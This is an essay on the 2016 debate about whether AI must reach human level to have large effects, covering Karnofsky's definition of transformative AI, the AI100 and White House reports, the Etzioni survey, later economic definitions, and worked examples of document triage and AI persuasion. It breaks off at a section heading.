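# Does AI Have to Reach Human Level to Matter? The 2016 Debate and the View of Intelligence as a Matter of Degree

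## What was disputed in 2016

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that require intelligence in people, such as playing chess, recognising a face or translating a letter. People inside and outside the field have usually measured its progress against human abilities, and many have assumed that the great changes would come once machines caught up. In 2016 a charitable funder, a study panel at Stanford University, the White House and several AI researchers each wrote about how they expected AI to affect the world, and how soon. Some thought machines could change a great deal while still lacking many human abilities.

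"The 2016 debate" is a label for those texts. Nobody brought the authors together or asked them a common question. Only an article by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni and the reply to it form a direct exchange. Comparing the other texts shows that the authors disagreed less than their conclusions suggest, because they were often talking about different machines.

### The vocabulary

*Human-level AI* is the loosest term in the debate. It means AI that can do what humans can do, but authors differ on whether that means everything humans can do or only most of it, and on whether the machine has to do it as cheaply. Surveys needed a firmer definition, so the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The same definition had appeared in the World Economic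 Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* in 2014.

Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) compared HLMI with two more demanding ideas. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can perform roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence* is Bostrom's word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Narrow AI*, by contrast, performs one task or a small family of tasks. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the main White House text on AI that year, gave game playing, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition as examples of narrow AI, and used "General AI" for AGI.

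Even careful writers confused these terms. When the Council cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, it reported that half the respondents gave "human-level General AI" at least an even chance of arriving by 2040, but Müller and Bostrom had asked about HLMI. A machine could do most jobs as well as an ordinary worker and still fail at a good part of the full range of cognitive tasks required for General AI. The survey's date for HLMI therefore doesn't apply to General AI, which should presumably come later.

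### From AlphaGo to November

The year's public argument started with AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five formal games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

People drew opposite lessons from this. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written on the eve of the match, Miles Brundage took the program's strength as a reminder that "human-level" is not a natural stopping point for a machine. He also warned that the field had so far shown general methods for building narrow systems, rather than a method for building general ones. Etzioni stressed AlphaGo's narrowness, telling Inverse that the hard part would be getting from highly engineered systems like it to one that works across a broad range of tasks. Karnofsky listed AlphaGo among the results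 of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and was struck by their range. In image recognition, for instance, the best team's error rate in a standard contest had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human.

Karnofsky's post appeared on 6 May, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. It introduced the term *transformative AI* for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He deliberately defined the term so that it could include systems that lack many human abilities. An older Open Philanthropy page on the same cause, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had focused on systems able to do "many or even all" of the cognitive tasks that humans perform.

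Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He based this partly on Müller and Bostrom's poll of the most-cited researchers, whose answers implied a 10% chance of HLMI by 2024 (taking the median) or 2034 (taking the mean). Since nearly anything that counted as HLMI would also count as transformative, transformative AI should be at least about as likely by those dates. But Karnofsky thought that respondents to such polls mostly answered off the cuff, and he relied more on long conversations with three fairly junior researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were working with some colleagues on a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. The list did not look especially long, several items might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky more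 or less conceded that this was thin evidence for a number. The advisers were his friends and not a representative sample, he could not publish most of what they had told him, and he did not expect the post to convince a sceptic.

Karnofsky acted on the number in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion post subtitled "The Philanthropic Opportunity". He announced that the funder would make AI risk a major priority and devote more senior staff time to it that year than to any other focus area. He worried about misuse, where someone uses a very powerful technology to do harm, and about accidents, where a capable system pursues a goal that its programmers specified badly. But he found a globally catastrophic accident plausible only for certain kinds of AI, not for everything he would call transformative.

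In September 2016 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term project at Stanford, published its first report, written by a panel of seventeen. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* covered only how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030, but it predicted large changes. Self-driving cars would soon be commonplace, and city-dwellers would own fewer cars and live further from work, which would change the layout of cities. Police forces would rely heavily on cameras, drones and predictive software. In many lines of work AI would take over tasks rather than whole jobs, at least in the near term.

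The panel expected all of this to come from specialised systems, each the product of years of separate work, and saw no "general purpose" AI anywhere. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", reasoning that nobody had built a machine with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely to in the near future.

Etzioni, who sat on that panel and was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September criticising what he saw as alarmist coverage of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. His evidence was a survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had written in March, on his behalf, to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for long and significant contributions to the field. It asked them only when we will achieve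 superintelligence, defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

Eighty fellows answered, or 41%.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, which put more than nine in ten of the respondents on his side. But the third answer, more than 25 years, covered a very wide range of views. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes one respondent who wrote "Centuries most likely. But not never," and someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have had to choose the same answer.

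The White House published its own report on 12 October, after five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses. The Council wrote that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate narrow AI from General AI, that decades of attempts to cross it by expanding narrow systems had made little progress, and that General AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should therefore have "little impact on current policy".

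The Council held that government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not fears about General AI were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and fund research on longer-term capabilities. This argument does not depend on the Council's forecast, and if it is right, the date of General AI hardly matters to a policymaker. But it is right only if the safeguards that suit present systems are also good preparation for much stronger ones, and some of the people who had answered the call for comments doubted this. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a selection of the responses by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes one from MIRI researcher Andrew Critch. He argued that machine learning had advanced by building things and seeing what happens, and that nobody should approach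 a superintelligent machine in that way.

There is also some tension in the report about the chasm. The Council had asked researchers how a government could tell that General AI was approaching. Some pointed to a single method that would do the work of several, or to progress on particular technical problems such as transferring learning from one task to another. Others expected narrow systems to broaden gradually until one of them could handle a wide range of loosely structured tasks. They suggested a robot that cleans houses as well as a person does as a milestone. This last view implies gradual progress toward General AI, whereas the Council had described a chasm. The Council did not choose between these answers, and recommended that officials monitor milestones. President Obama made a similar point in a *Wired* interview that MIRI quotes, saying that General AI was still a reasonably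 long way off but that it would be prudent to think about benchmarks that would show it coming.

The last text in the 2016 sequence is *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Etzioni by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale and research associate of Bostrom's institute, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *MIT Technology Review* published it with Etzioni's response of 2 November. Dafoe and Russell made two main complaints. Etzioni had presented his survey as showing that few experts think AI a threat to humanity, but the survey had no question about threats. He had also treated a distant risk as no risk. Russell had standing to object because he had taken part in the survey, answering "more than 25 years".

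They argued that a distant risk can still be real, and that nobody would accept distance in time as a reason to ignore climate change. Bostrom had written that his case did not depend on a breakthrough being near. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

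Dafoe and Russell's argument seems decisive against Etzioni's headline, but it establishes less about AI. Climate scientists can point to a measured process and a well-understood mechanism, and Rutherford's mistake is one case from a history that also includes many technologies that never arrived. Dafoe and Russell's positive evidence was Müller and Bostrom's poll of the hundred most-cited researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Its question was the right one, but only 29 of the hundred replied, so it was much smaller than Etzioni's poll.

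In his response, Etzioni apologised for printing an anonymous fellow's comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said the White House report had eased some of his concern about that.

### Where the positions crossed

Karnofsky made AI risk a priority and the AI100 panel found no imminent threat, but both expected AI to have large effects without reaching human level. They also nearly agreed about the present. Karnofsky thought the risks he described did not apply to the AI systems of 2016, and he considered it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a hundred years away.

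The remaining difference is partly due to their different aims. The panel described what was likely in an ordinary city over the next fifteen years, and its organisers had excluded military uses. Karnofsky was deciding where to put philanthropic money, on the principle that a small chance of an enormous effect can justify a large bet, and he counted autonomous weapons among the possible routes to transformation. Giving something a 10% chance is compatible with forecasting that it won't happen. They did disagree about what would make a machine dangerous. The panel thought it would need long-term goals and intent of its own. Karnofsky thought an accident required only a capable system and a badly specified goal, and misuse did not require even that, since the bad intent would come from people. The panel also accepted that people could misuse AI.

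The White House was closer to these two than its remark about superintelligence suggests. In the letter that opens the report, the President's advisers called it very unlikely that machines would match human intelligence across the board within twenty years, but expected them to overtake people on more and more tasks. A follow-up White House report on automation forecast greater wealth, structural change in the economy and a need for "aggressive policy action" to help workers who lost out. None of this required General AI. Karnofsky's 10% is also compatible with the advisers' doubts about General AI, because he was forecasting something that could arrive without it.

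Etzioni and his critics were arguing about superintelligence. Karnofsky had avoided that frame by defining AI through its effects, and the panel had avoided it by looking at one application after another. A survey on superintelligence can't settle whether AI will change the world before it becomes superintelligent. All twenty of the fellows who answered "never" could have believed, without contradiction, that narrow systems would upend the labour market by 2030.

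Even on superintelligence, the two sides were closer than the headlines suggested. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over fifty or a hundred years, but he rejected the idea that it was urgent. Many researchers seem to have felt the same way. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 63% of respondents rated work on badly aimed AI goals as less valuable than other work in the field, according to figures in the blog Slate Star Codex. How far away a risk is affects whether anyone can usefully work on it yet, though it is little evidence of whether the risk is real. Karnofsky had long held back for this reason, thinking that the AI that eventually mattered would be too unlike present systems for early technical work to help. He changed his mind partly because he had come to take the twenty-year case seriously, and partly because his advisers could name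 problems that people could already study.

In a later article for *MIT Technology Review*, summarised in the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", early signs that AGI is near, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. These are odd choices for early signs, because either would be a very large change in itself, whether or not AGI followed.

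### Three claims that need separating

Writers in 2016 did not all mean the same thing by the claim that AI doesn't have to reach human level to matter.

One interpretation is that AI can have large effects without reaching human level. Karnofsky, the panel and the White House each held a version of this view, but Karnofsky meant effects on the scale of another industrial revolution, while the others meant something closer to major changes in cities or labour markets. Testing this view requires looking at what AI systems do in laboratories, firms and governments, and at whether the abilities they lack limit those effects.

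Saying that AI need not reach human level to matter can also mean that human level is a poor measure for machines. Brundage came closest to this view in his remark about AlphaGo. The panel regarded human intelligence as a natural benchmark for the field because nothing else is as versatile, but denied that a system must match some human ability to count as intelligent. One can accept that AI will have large effects before it reaches human level and still use human level as the measure. The White House did both, treating General AI as the milestone to watch for while expecting upheaval well before it.

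The final claim, which the panel stated outright, is that intelligence is a matter of degree, so that a pocket calculator and a human brain sit on one multidimensional spectrum. This may lend a little support to the claim about effects, but neither claim follows from the other. Someone could accept that machines become intelligent gradually and still think they will have little effect on the economy until they acquire the last few abilities that people still have to supply.

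## Defining advanced AI by its effects

Whether AI can matter before it reaches human level depends on how large an effect has to be to count. Karnofsky worked for a funder that compares causes by how many people a development would affect and how deeply. He therefore began with the largest changes he could find in history, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and asked whether AI could cause another that large. This let him set aside whether a machine could have consciousness or emotions, which he didn't think affected its impact.

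### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky admitted that his broad definition, a transition at least comparable to one of those two revolutions, left a great deal to individual judgment. So he added a detailed definition, which a development meets if it satisfies any one of three conditions:

- The *science condition*: AI systems can do everything human scientists would have to do, without human help, to develop some other technology, and that technology eventually gets wide credit as the main driver of such a transition.
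- The *jobs condition*: AI systems can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its total wages, without help and for roughly what it would cost to employ people.
- The *AI-centred condition*: a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky expected that almost anything meeting the detailed one would also meet the broad one. If AI could do most of the jobs of 2016 but governments everywhere banned it from doing them, it would meet the jobs condition without causing a transition. If AI made human scientists so productive that they remade the world's industries, it would meet the broad definition but not the science condition, because it had help. Karnofsky wrote "unaided" to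 clearly distinguish what he had in mind from the systems of 2016, not because he thought scientists would necessarily stay out of the work.

He wanted a less restrictive term than AGI, HLMI or superintelligence. He thought any of those would probably meet the jobs condition, but that AI could also transform the world by outperforming people in just a few domains. He imagined systems that read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments, systems that speed up only a few important sciences, and systems that let a state interpret huge amounts of surveillance data with little human labour. Their risks and benefits might differ from those of a superintelligence, and a funder that watched only for AGI could overlook them.

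These examples mostly fit the broad definition better than the detailed one. A system that designs excellent experiments but can't run them doesn't do all the necessary work of a scientist. Karnofsky said that whether the surveillance case would count depended on how it played out. So machines that lack many human abilities could qualify mainly under the broad definition and the AI-centred condition, and much less under the other two conditions.

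### Many routes to 10%

Karnofsky also needed an inclusive term for his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. His view relied partly on there being many possible routes to it, some of which did not require copying most of what a human brain does.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are three routes and each has a 4% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. If all three depend on the same breakthrough, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 4%.

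Karnofsky's evidence suggests the routes were closely linked. Many people he talked to assumed that AI would advance through a very large number of specialised insights, with one kind of algorithm for reading papers, say, and another for choosing research questions. Others expected a few general methods to work almost everywhere. He thought the evidence of 2016 was compatible with both views, but his hopes for the twenty-year window rested on the general methods. He thought one to three more breakthroughs as broad as deep learning might give machines better-than-human performance in a large number of intellectual domains. Most of the routes would open at once with such breakthroughs and become harder without them, so the number of routes adds less to the 10% than one might expect. He gave no separate estimate for AI that transforms the world through surveillance alone or through a single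 science.

He did better on the general methods. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recall in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that economists writing about AI in 2019 focused on systems that excelled at specific tasks, and that general-purpose language models, which produce text and can work across many professions, arrived soon afterwards.

The historical rate of such transitions is also too low to give 10%. Two in about 10,000 years works out at 0.4% for any twenty-year period, and one in the last 300 years at just under 7%. Karnofsky used the two revolutions only to show that such events have precedents, and to suggest that each had made another more likely. To put the 10% in context, he compared it with his odds for other developments. He gave a 5% chance or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years, and the same odds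 to a pill that worked extremely well against a broad range of cancers. He was highly confident that a full investigation would support 1% for AI, but only fairly confident that it would support 10%.

### How large a change

Most people who came across the term "transformative AI" took it to mean something much smaller than Open Philanthropy, the funder, intended. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), who worked for the funder, attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, which changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

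The figures behind the charts come from Muehlhauser's personal project, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* Before industrialisation, world average life expectancy may have varied by about five years. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. World output per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800, then rose to $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Muehlhauser assumed for convenience that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause of these gains, but warned that this was "quite plausibly wrong". He thought even a universal cure for cancer would probably have a vastly smaller impact than AI that could automate most human labour.

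On this scale, the rearranged cities and fewer private cars that the AI100 panel forecast would be nowhere near transformative. One of Karnofsky's own examples, AI that speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, may not qualify either, because the Scientific Revolution is one of the lesser events in Muehlhauser's charts.

This leaves a wide gap between a useful product and another Industrial Revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) divides this gap into levels. It argues that transformative change of any size is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. Such changes differ in how many parts of life they affect and how extreme they are.

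| Level | What the AI could change irreversibly | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Equally broad, and extreme enough to shift the main measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

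Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would call Karnofsky's transformative AI "radically transformative". They use plain "transformative" for AI with effects on the scale of electricity's. They thought AI that already existed could be narrowly transformative if people used it more widely, for example in surveillance or swarms of armed drones, and that better language models might be enough for the electricity level. They also thought AI could plausibly become radically transformative without reaching human level, perhaps as a collection of separate services that together did most economically relevant tasks.

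The split is useful because it lets the many researchers who thought another Industrial Revolution was centuries away or impossible still discuss a change the size of electricity. Irreversibility is a weaker part of the scheme. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's own examples of technological lock-in include the QWERTY keyboard, which has outlasted its rivals since the 1870s but has had little effect on society. The scheme therefore has to rely mostly on breadth and extremity, and judging them still takes a good deal of discretion.

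They also left open whether the lower levels would come first. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading directly to anything broader, and a sudden technical advance might bring radical change without smaller changes first. If so, a government couldn't infer much about what comes next from modest effects today.

### Work, hindsight and place

Karnofsky wanted to avoid comparing machines with human minds. The science and jobs conditions do compare them with human workers, but they arguably use human work to measure the size of AI's effects, much as engineers rate engines in horsepower without supposing that an engine resembles a horse. AI could meet the jobs condition by methods no person would use, while failing at all the work that earns the other half of the world's wages.

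I think this reply works for jobs but not for science, where the condition requires *all* the necessary functions. A system that lacked one ability, such as handling laboratory equipment, would not qualify, however much it sped up research. Within science, the condition therefore comes close to requiring human-level AI.

In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) point out another difficulty with counting tasks. People take up new tasks as machines take over old ones, so the share of human work that machines can do depends on which year's tasks are counted. Machines have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks that people did in 1800. Karnofsky avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks at 2016. A list fixed at 1800 would also have given the right answer, since the machines that took over that work did bring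 an industrial revolution. But they took two centuries to do so, so passing such a test shows little about how fast the world is changing.

A more serious problem is that nobody can confirm an effect until it has happened, but funders and governments have to act beforehand. Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution in Britain to between about 1760 and 1830, yet by 1850 world output per person had risen only to 300 dollars. Muehlhauser answered that developments can lock in an effect long before it appears. The eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, when little of it had happened. That may well be true, but it wouldn't have helped anyone in 1810 recognize that the impact was coming.

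A better answer is to define the term by what AI could do. The jobs condition does this, because someone can test whether a system does a task, and what it costs, before any employer buys it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone likewise defined their levels by an AI technology's *potential* for irreversible change. This approach is reasonable in principle, since a substance is poisonous before anyone swallows it. But toxicologists know a lot about doses and bodies, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how societies respond to AI. Defining AI by its potential effects therefore means measuring an ability and then forecasting its effects, and people can disagree about the forecast even when they agree about the ability.

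Weak economic statistics don't settle such disagreements. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued that optimism about a technology and disappointing productivity figures can both be justified, and that one should expect to see them together while an economy reorganises. This is a sensible warning against dismissing AI too early, but it also makes a forecast of transformation harder to refute, because optimists and sceptics then both expect disappointing figures.

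Effects also depend on where a technology is used, so calling an AI system "transformative" partly describes the society that uses it. Life expectancy rose first in the countries that industrialised early, and much later in China and India. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observed that a state willing to pay for widespread surveillance could already carry it out, but that its effect on dissent would depend more on politics than on technology.

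One can reply that the Industrial Revolution was just as uneven and still changed the world, so the right test is the total effect over the long run. Karnofsky's jobs condition does use worldwide totals, but it can be met through either jobs or wages. Workers in rich countries are a minority of the world's workers but earn a large share of its wages. Software that did well-paid desk work might therefore meet the condition on wages alone, while most people, including those on farms and building sites, went on doing work it couldn't do. The label would then be accurate but not very informative for those people.

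### The term in 2025 and 2026

The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still uses the term. It has a fund called Navigating Transformative AI, according to My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*. In 2026 it also invited proposals for work on global health "in an Era of Transformative AI" and expected to allocate $10–30 million to them, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

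Economists have tried to define transformative AI with numerical thresholds for growth. The published version of the draft agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), uses total factor productivity, roughly the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the agenda defines transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of this measure to at least three to five times its historical average. The 2024 draft had mentioned a stricter threshold used by others, output growth of at least 30% a year, about ten times the average of the industrial age. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also lists a tenfold acceleration in growth and the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour as common ways to make Karnofsky's idea measurable.

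A growth threshold has the advantage that nobody has to compare a machine with a person, but it is hard to meet. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique of such forecasts, notes that much of the research connecting AI with productivity comes from economists trying to explain why productivity growth has slowed in most industrialised countries. The statistics may also miss some of AI's effects. In a chapter summarised by Agrawal and colleagues, Coyle and Poquiz argue that GDP leaves out free digital goods and improvements in personalised services.

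More importantly, a growth threshold leaves out Karnofsky's AI-centred condition. A government could use AI to make itself impossible to remove while its economy grew at 2% a year. This would not meet the threshold, even though it might be one of the largest political changes in history.

Other recent authors have gone back to defining the term by ability. Agrawal and colleagues asked the economists at a September 2025 conference to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, a former adviser to Karnofsky who now heads the AI company Anthropic. He uses it to mean millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in virtually all cognitive domains and work 10 to 100 times faster. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI as a set of algorithms that lets unaided machines perform every economically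 valuable task better than humans.

This last definition reverses Karnofsky's by making transformative AI harder to reach than HLMI, which covers only most jobs. It also rules out, by definition, AI that transforms the world without reaching human level. The definition suits a paper on redistribution, because under full automation most people could no longer live on wages. But applying a date or probability from one of these works to another would repeat the kind of mistake the White House made with Müller and Bostrom's survey.

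Some authors now use "transformative AI" more loosely. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three paths through 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth, which is far less than an industrial revolution would bring.

### The three conditions in late 2026

To settle the science condition, someone would have to demonstrate AI developing a major technology from the choice of problem to a working result, including the experiments, without help from scientists. Nobody had publicly demonstrated this by October 2026. Discoveries that AI helps people make are evidence of progress, but they don't meet the condition while people still choose the problems or run the experiments. An early test may come from AI research itself, where most experiments run on computers. Even after a complete success, confirming the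 condition would take years, because the resulting technology would still have to drive a transition.

The jobs condition is easier to check. Someone would have to list the tasks that people did for pay in 2016, weight them by employment and wages worldwide, and test whether AI systems can do them without help, and at what cost. Many published estimates measure something less demanding, such as whether AI could affect a task rather than do it unaided. One that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal cite in their draft found that GPT-4, an older language model from 2023, could significantly affect at least half the tasks in 19% of American jobs.

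AI almost certainly can't yet do the work that made up most of the world's jobs, because so much of that work is physical. In late 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was that a reliable general-purpose household robot would arrive in 2035. The wage half of the condition is closer to being met, since office work is better paid, but it is probably unmet too. *Redistributive Policies* describes AI's economic impact outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing as disappointing so far. If AI could already do half the world's paid work by value at the price of human labour, employers would have a very strong reason to use it, and the impact would probably be larger. This evidence is indirect, because firms can take years to adopt a technology that already works.

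AI could pass the lower, electricity-sized test well before it meets the jobs condition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's main indicator for that level is a rise in productivity across the economy. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has made a similar bet with Robert Gordon, that productivity growth in American private business outside farming would average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. One of Brynjolfsson's co-authors claims in a post, *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, that the effect has arrived, but concedes that "probably" would have been more accurate. Even if Brynjolfsson wins, that wouldn't quite prove that AI had passed the test. RAND, a research institute, explains that output per hour also rises when workers become more skilled or get more equipment, so economists would have to separate those causes from AI's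 contribution to total factor productivity.

The AI-centred condition would require evidence of a lasting change in power across much of the world, with AI as its main cause. Such a change could appear in two of Muehlhauser's six measures, the share of people who live in democracies and the capacity to make war. If the share of people in democracies fell and stayed down, researchers would still have to show that AI surveillance was responsible and not older methods of repression. Nobody has shown that AI has caused a lasting change in power on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

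Still, missing human abilities matter least for this condition. A network of cameras can recognise faces and track people through a city without being able to hold a conversation, do research or fill most jobs. This condition is also the hardest of the three to check in advance, because testing the cameras could not show what a government would do with them or whether its citizens could ever reverse it.

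## How systems that lack many human abilities can have large effects

A camera network does not need most human abilities because police officers, clerks and ordinary software do the rest of the surveillance work. AI that reads, writes or plans can rely on people in the same way. The abilities it lacks matter only where no person or other system supplies them, so it can still have large effects in at least four ways.

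The most obvious way for a system that lacks many human abilities to have a large effect is to outperform people in a single field that a lot of other activity depends on. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel gave the example of software that schedules thousands of daily arrivals and departures at an airport faster than people could. The software can't fly or repair an aircraft, but the airport employs people who can, and a better schedule lets them get more done.

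AI can also do a job worse than people do, but so cheaply that its owner uses it for work nobody would have paid a person to do. The alternative is then no work at all, so even mediocre work can be useful as long as its mistakes are harmless or easy to catch.

A system can also act faster, and in more copies, than people can supervise. One program might make thousands of decisions before anyone has checked the first. Because copies of a program share its faults, they tend to make the same mistake at the same time, whereas human clerks make different ones.

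AI can also extend what people can do. The user supplies the goals, judgement and physical work, and the system supplies something the user lacks, such as knowledge of a foreign language or the ability to write software.

These ways of having large effects overlap, since a system may be better or cheaper than a person because it is faster. It helps to separate them because they fail for different reasons. For instance, a system that does cheap work fails where errors have serious consequences, while one meant to help a person fails if it can't supply what that person lacks.

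### A weak reader and a million documents

Suppose an agency holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 1%, or 10,000, are important. Its fifty analysts together read 5,000 documents a day and catch 95% of the important ones they read. If they pick documents at random, about 50 of the day's 5,000 will be important, and they will find about 48.

The agency then buys a program that reads less well than its analysts do. It catches only 70% of the documents that matter and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, but it can scan the whole collection overnight. It produces 7,000 correct flags and 19,800 false ones, so about 26% of the flagged documents matter, compared with 1% of the whole collection. Analysts who check 5,000 flagged documents will therefore see about 1,306 that matter. They catch 95% of those, or about 1,240, roughly 26 times as many as before.

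The analysts are no better at reading than they were, and they read no more. The program has only improved the pile they read from. Their checking is now the limit, because at 5,000 a day they need more than five days to get through the flags from one night's scan. This affects which improvements to the program are worth having:

| Program | Share of flags that matter | Important documents found in a day |
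|---|---|---|
| None (analysts read at random) | 1% | 48 |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 2% | 26% | 1,240 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 32% | 1,540 |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 1% | 41% | 1,970 |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 10% | 7% | 310 |

Making the program as good as the analysts at spotting what matters raises the day's finds by only about a quarter. Halving its false alarms raises them by nearly 60%, even if it remains much worse than the analysts at spotting what matters. So how close the program comes to human reading ability is a poor guide to its usefulness to this agency.

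The example makes the program look more useful than it would be in some ways. Analysts who already used a keyword search would gain less, because they would start from a pile with a higher share of important documents. Checking thousands of mostly wrong flags is dull, and analysts might not keep catching 95%. The program also misses 3,000 important documents, which no analyst will now see unless someone reads the unflagged pile. That is acceptable for an agency looking for good leads, but not for one that has to find every warning of an attack, particularly if the people planning the attack learn what the program misses.

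The example suggests that the software in Karnofsky's surveillance case need not be very good. A police force with fifty analysts could use it to follow up on far more people without hiring anyone.

### Persuasion at machine speed

Persuasion is one field where AI now outperforms experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with a language model or a person who tried to change their mind, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

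The human side included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points on average, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more.

Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what that AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did 1.0 point better afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

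AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds over it, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across humans and machines, the number of claims predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The participants were also bad at telling when a persuader was making things up.

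AI's lead therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say in a short time, and much less from a deeper understanding of people. A messaging service could limit the effect by capping the length and pace of replies. But whether AI is more persuasive or just types faster makes little difference to a charity that wants donations. In the last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected over £800,000 for Save the Children. After the chat, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21.

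The effects fade, however. When the researchers contacted participants five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating after about four and a half months. The participants had also volunteered for paid surveys, and few voters would give a campaign fifteen minutes of their attention without being paid. A campaign that wanted lasting results would probably have to talk to people repeatedly, which AI makes much cheaper, but it would still have to get them to answer.

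### Attacks in many copies

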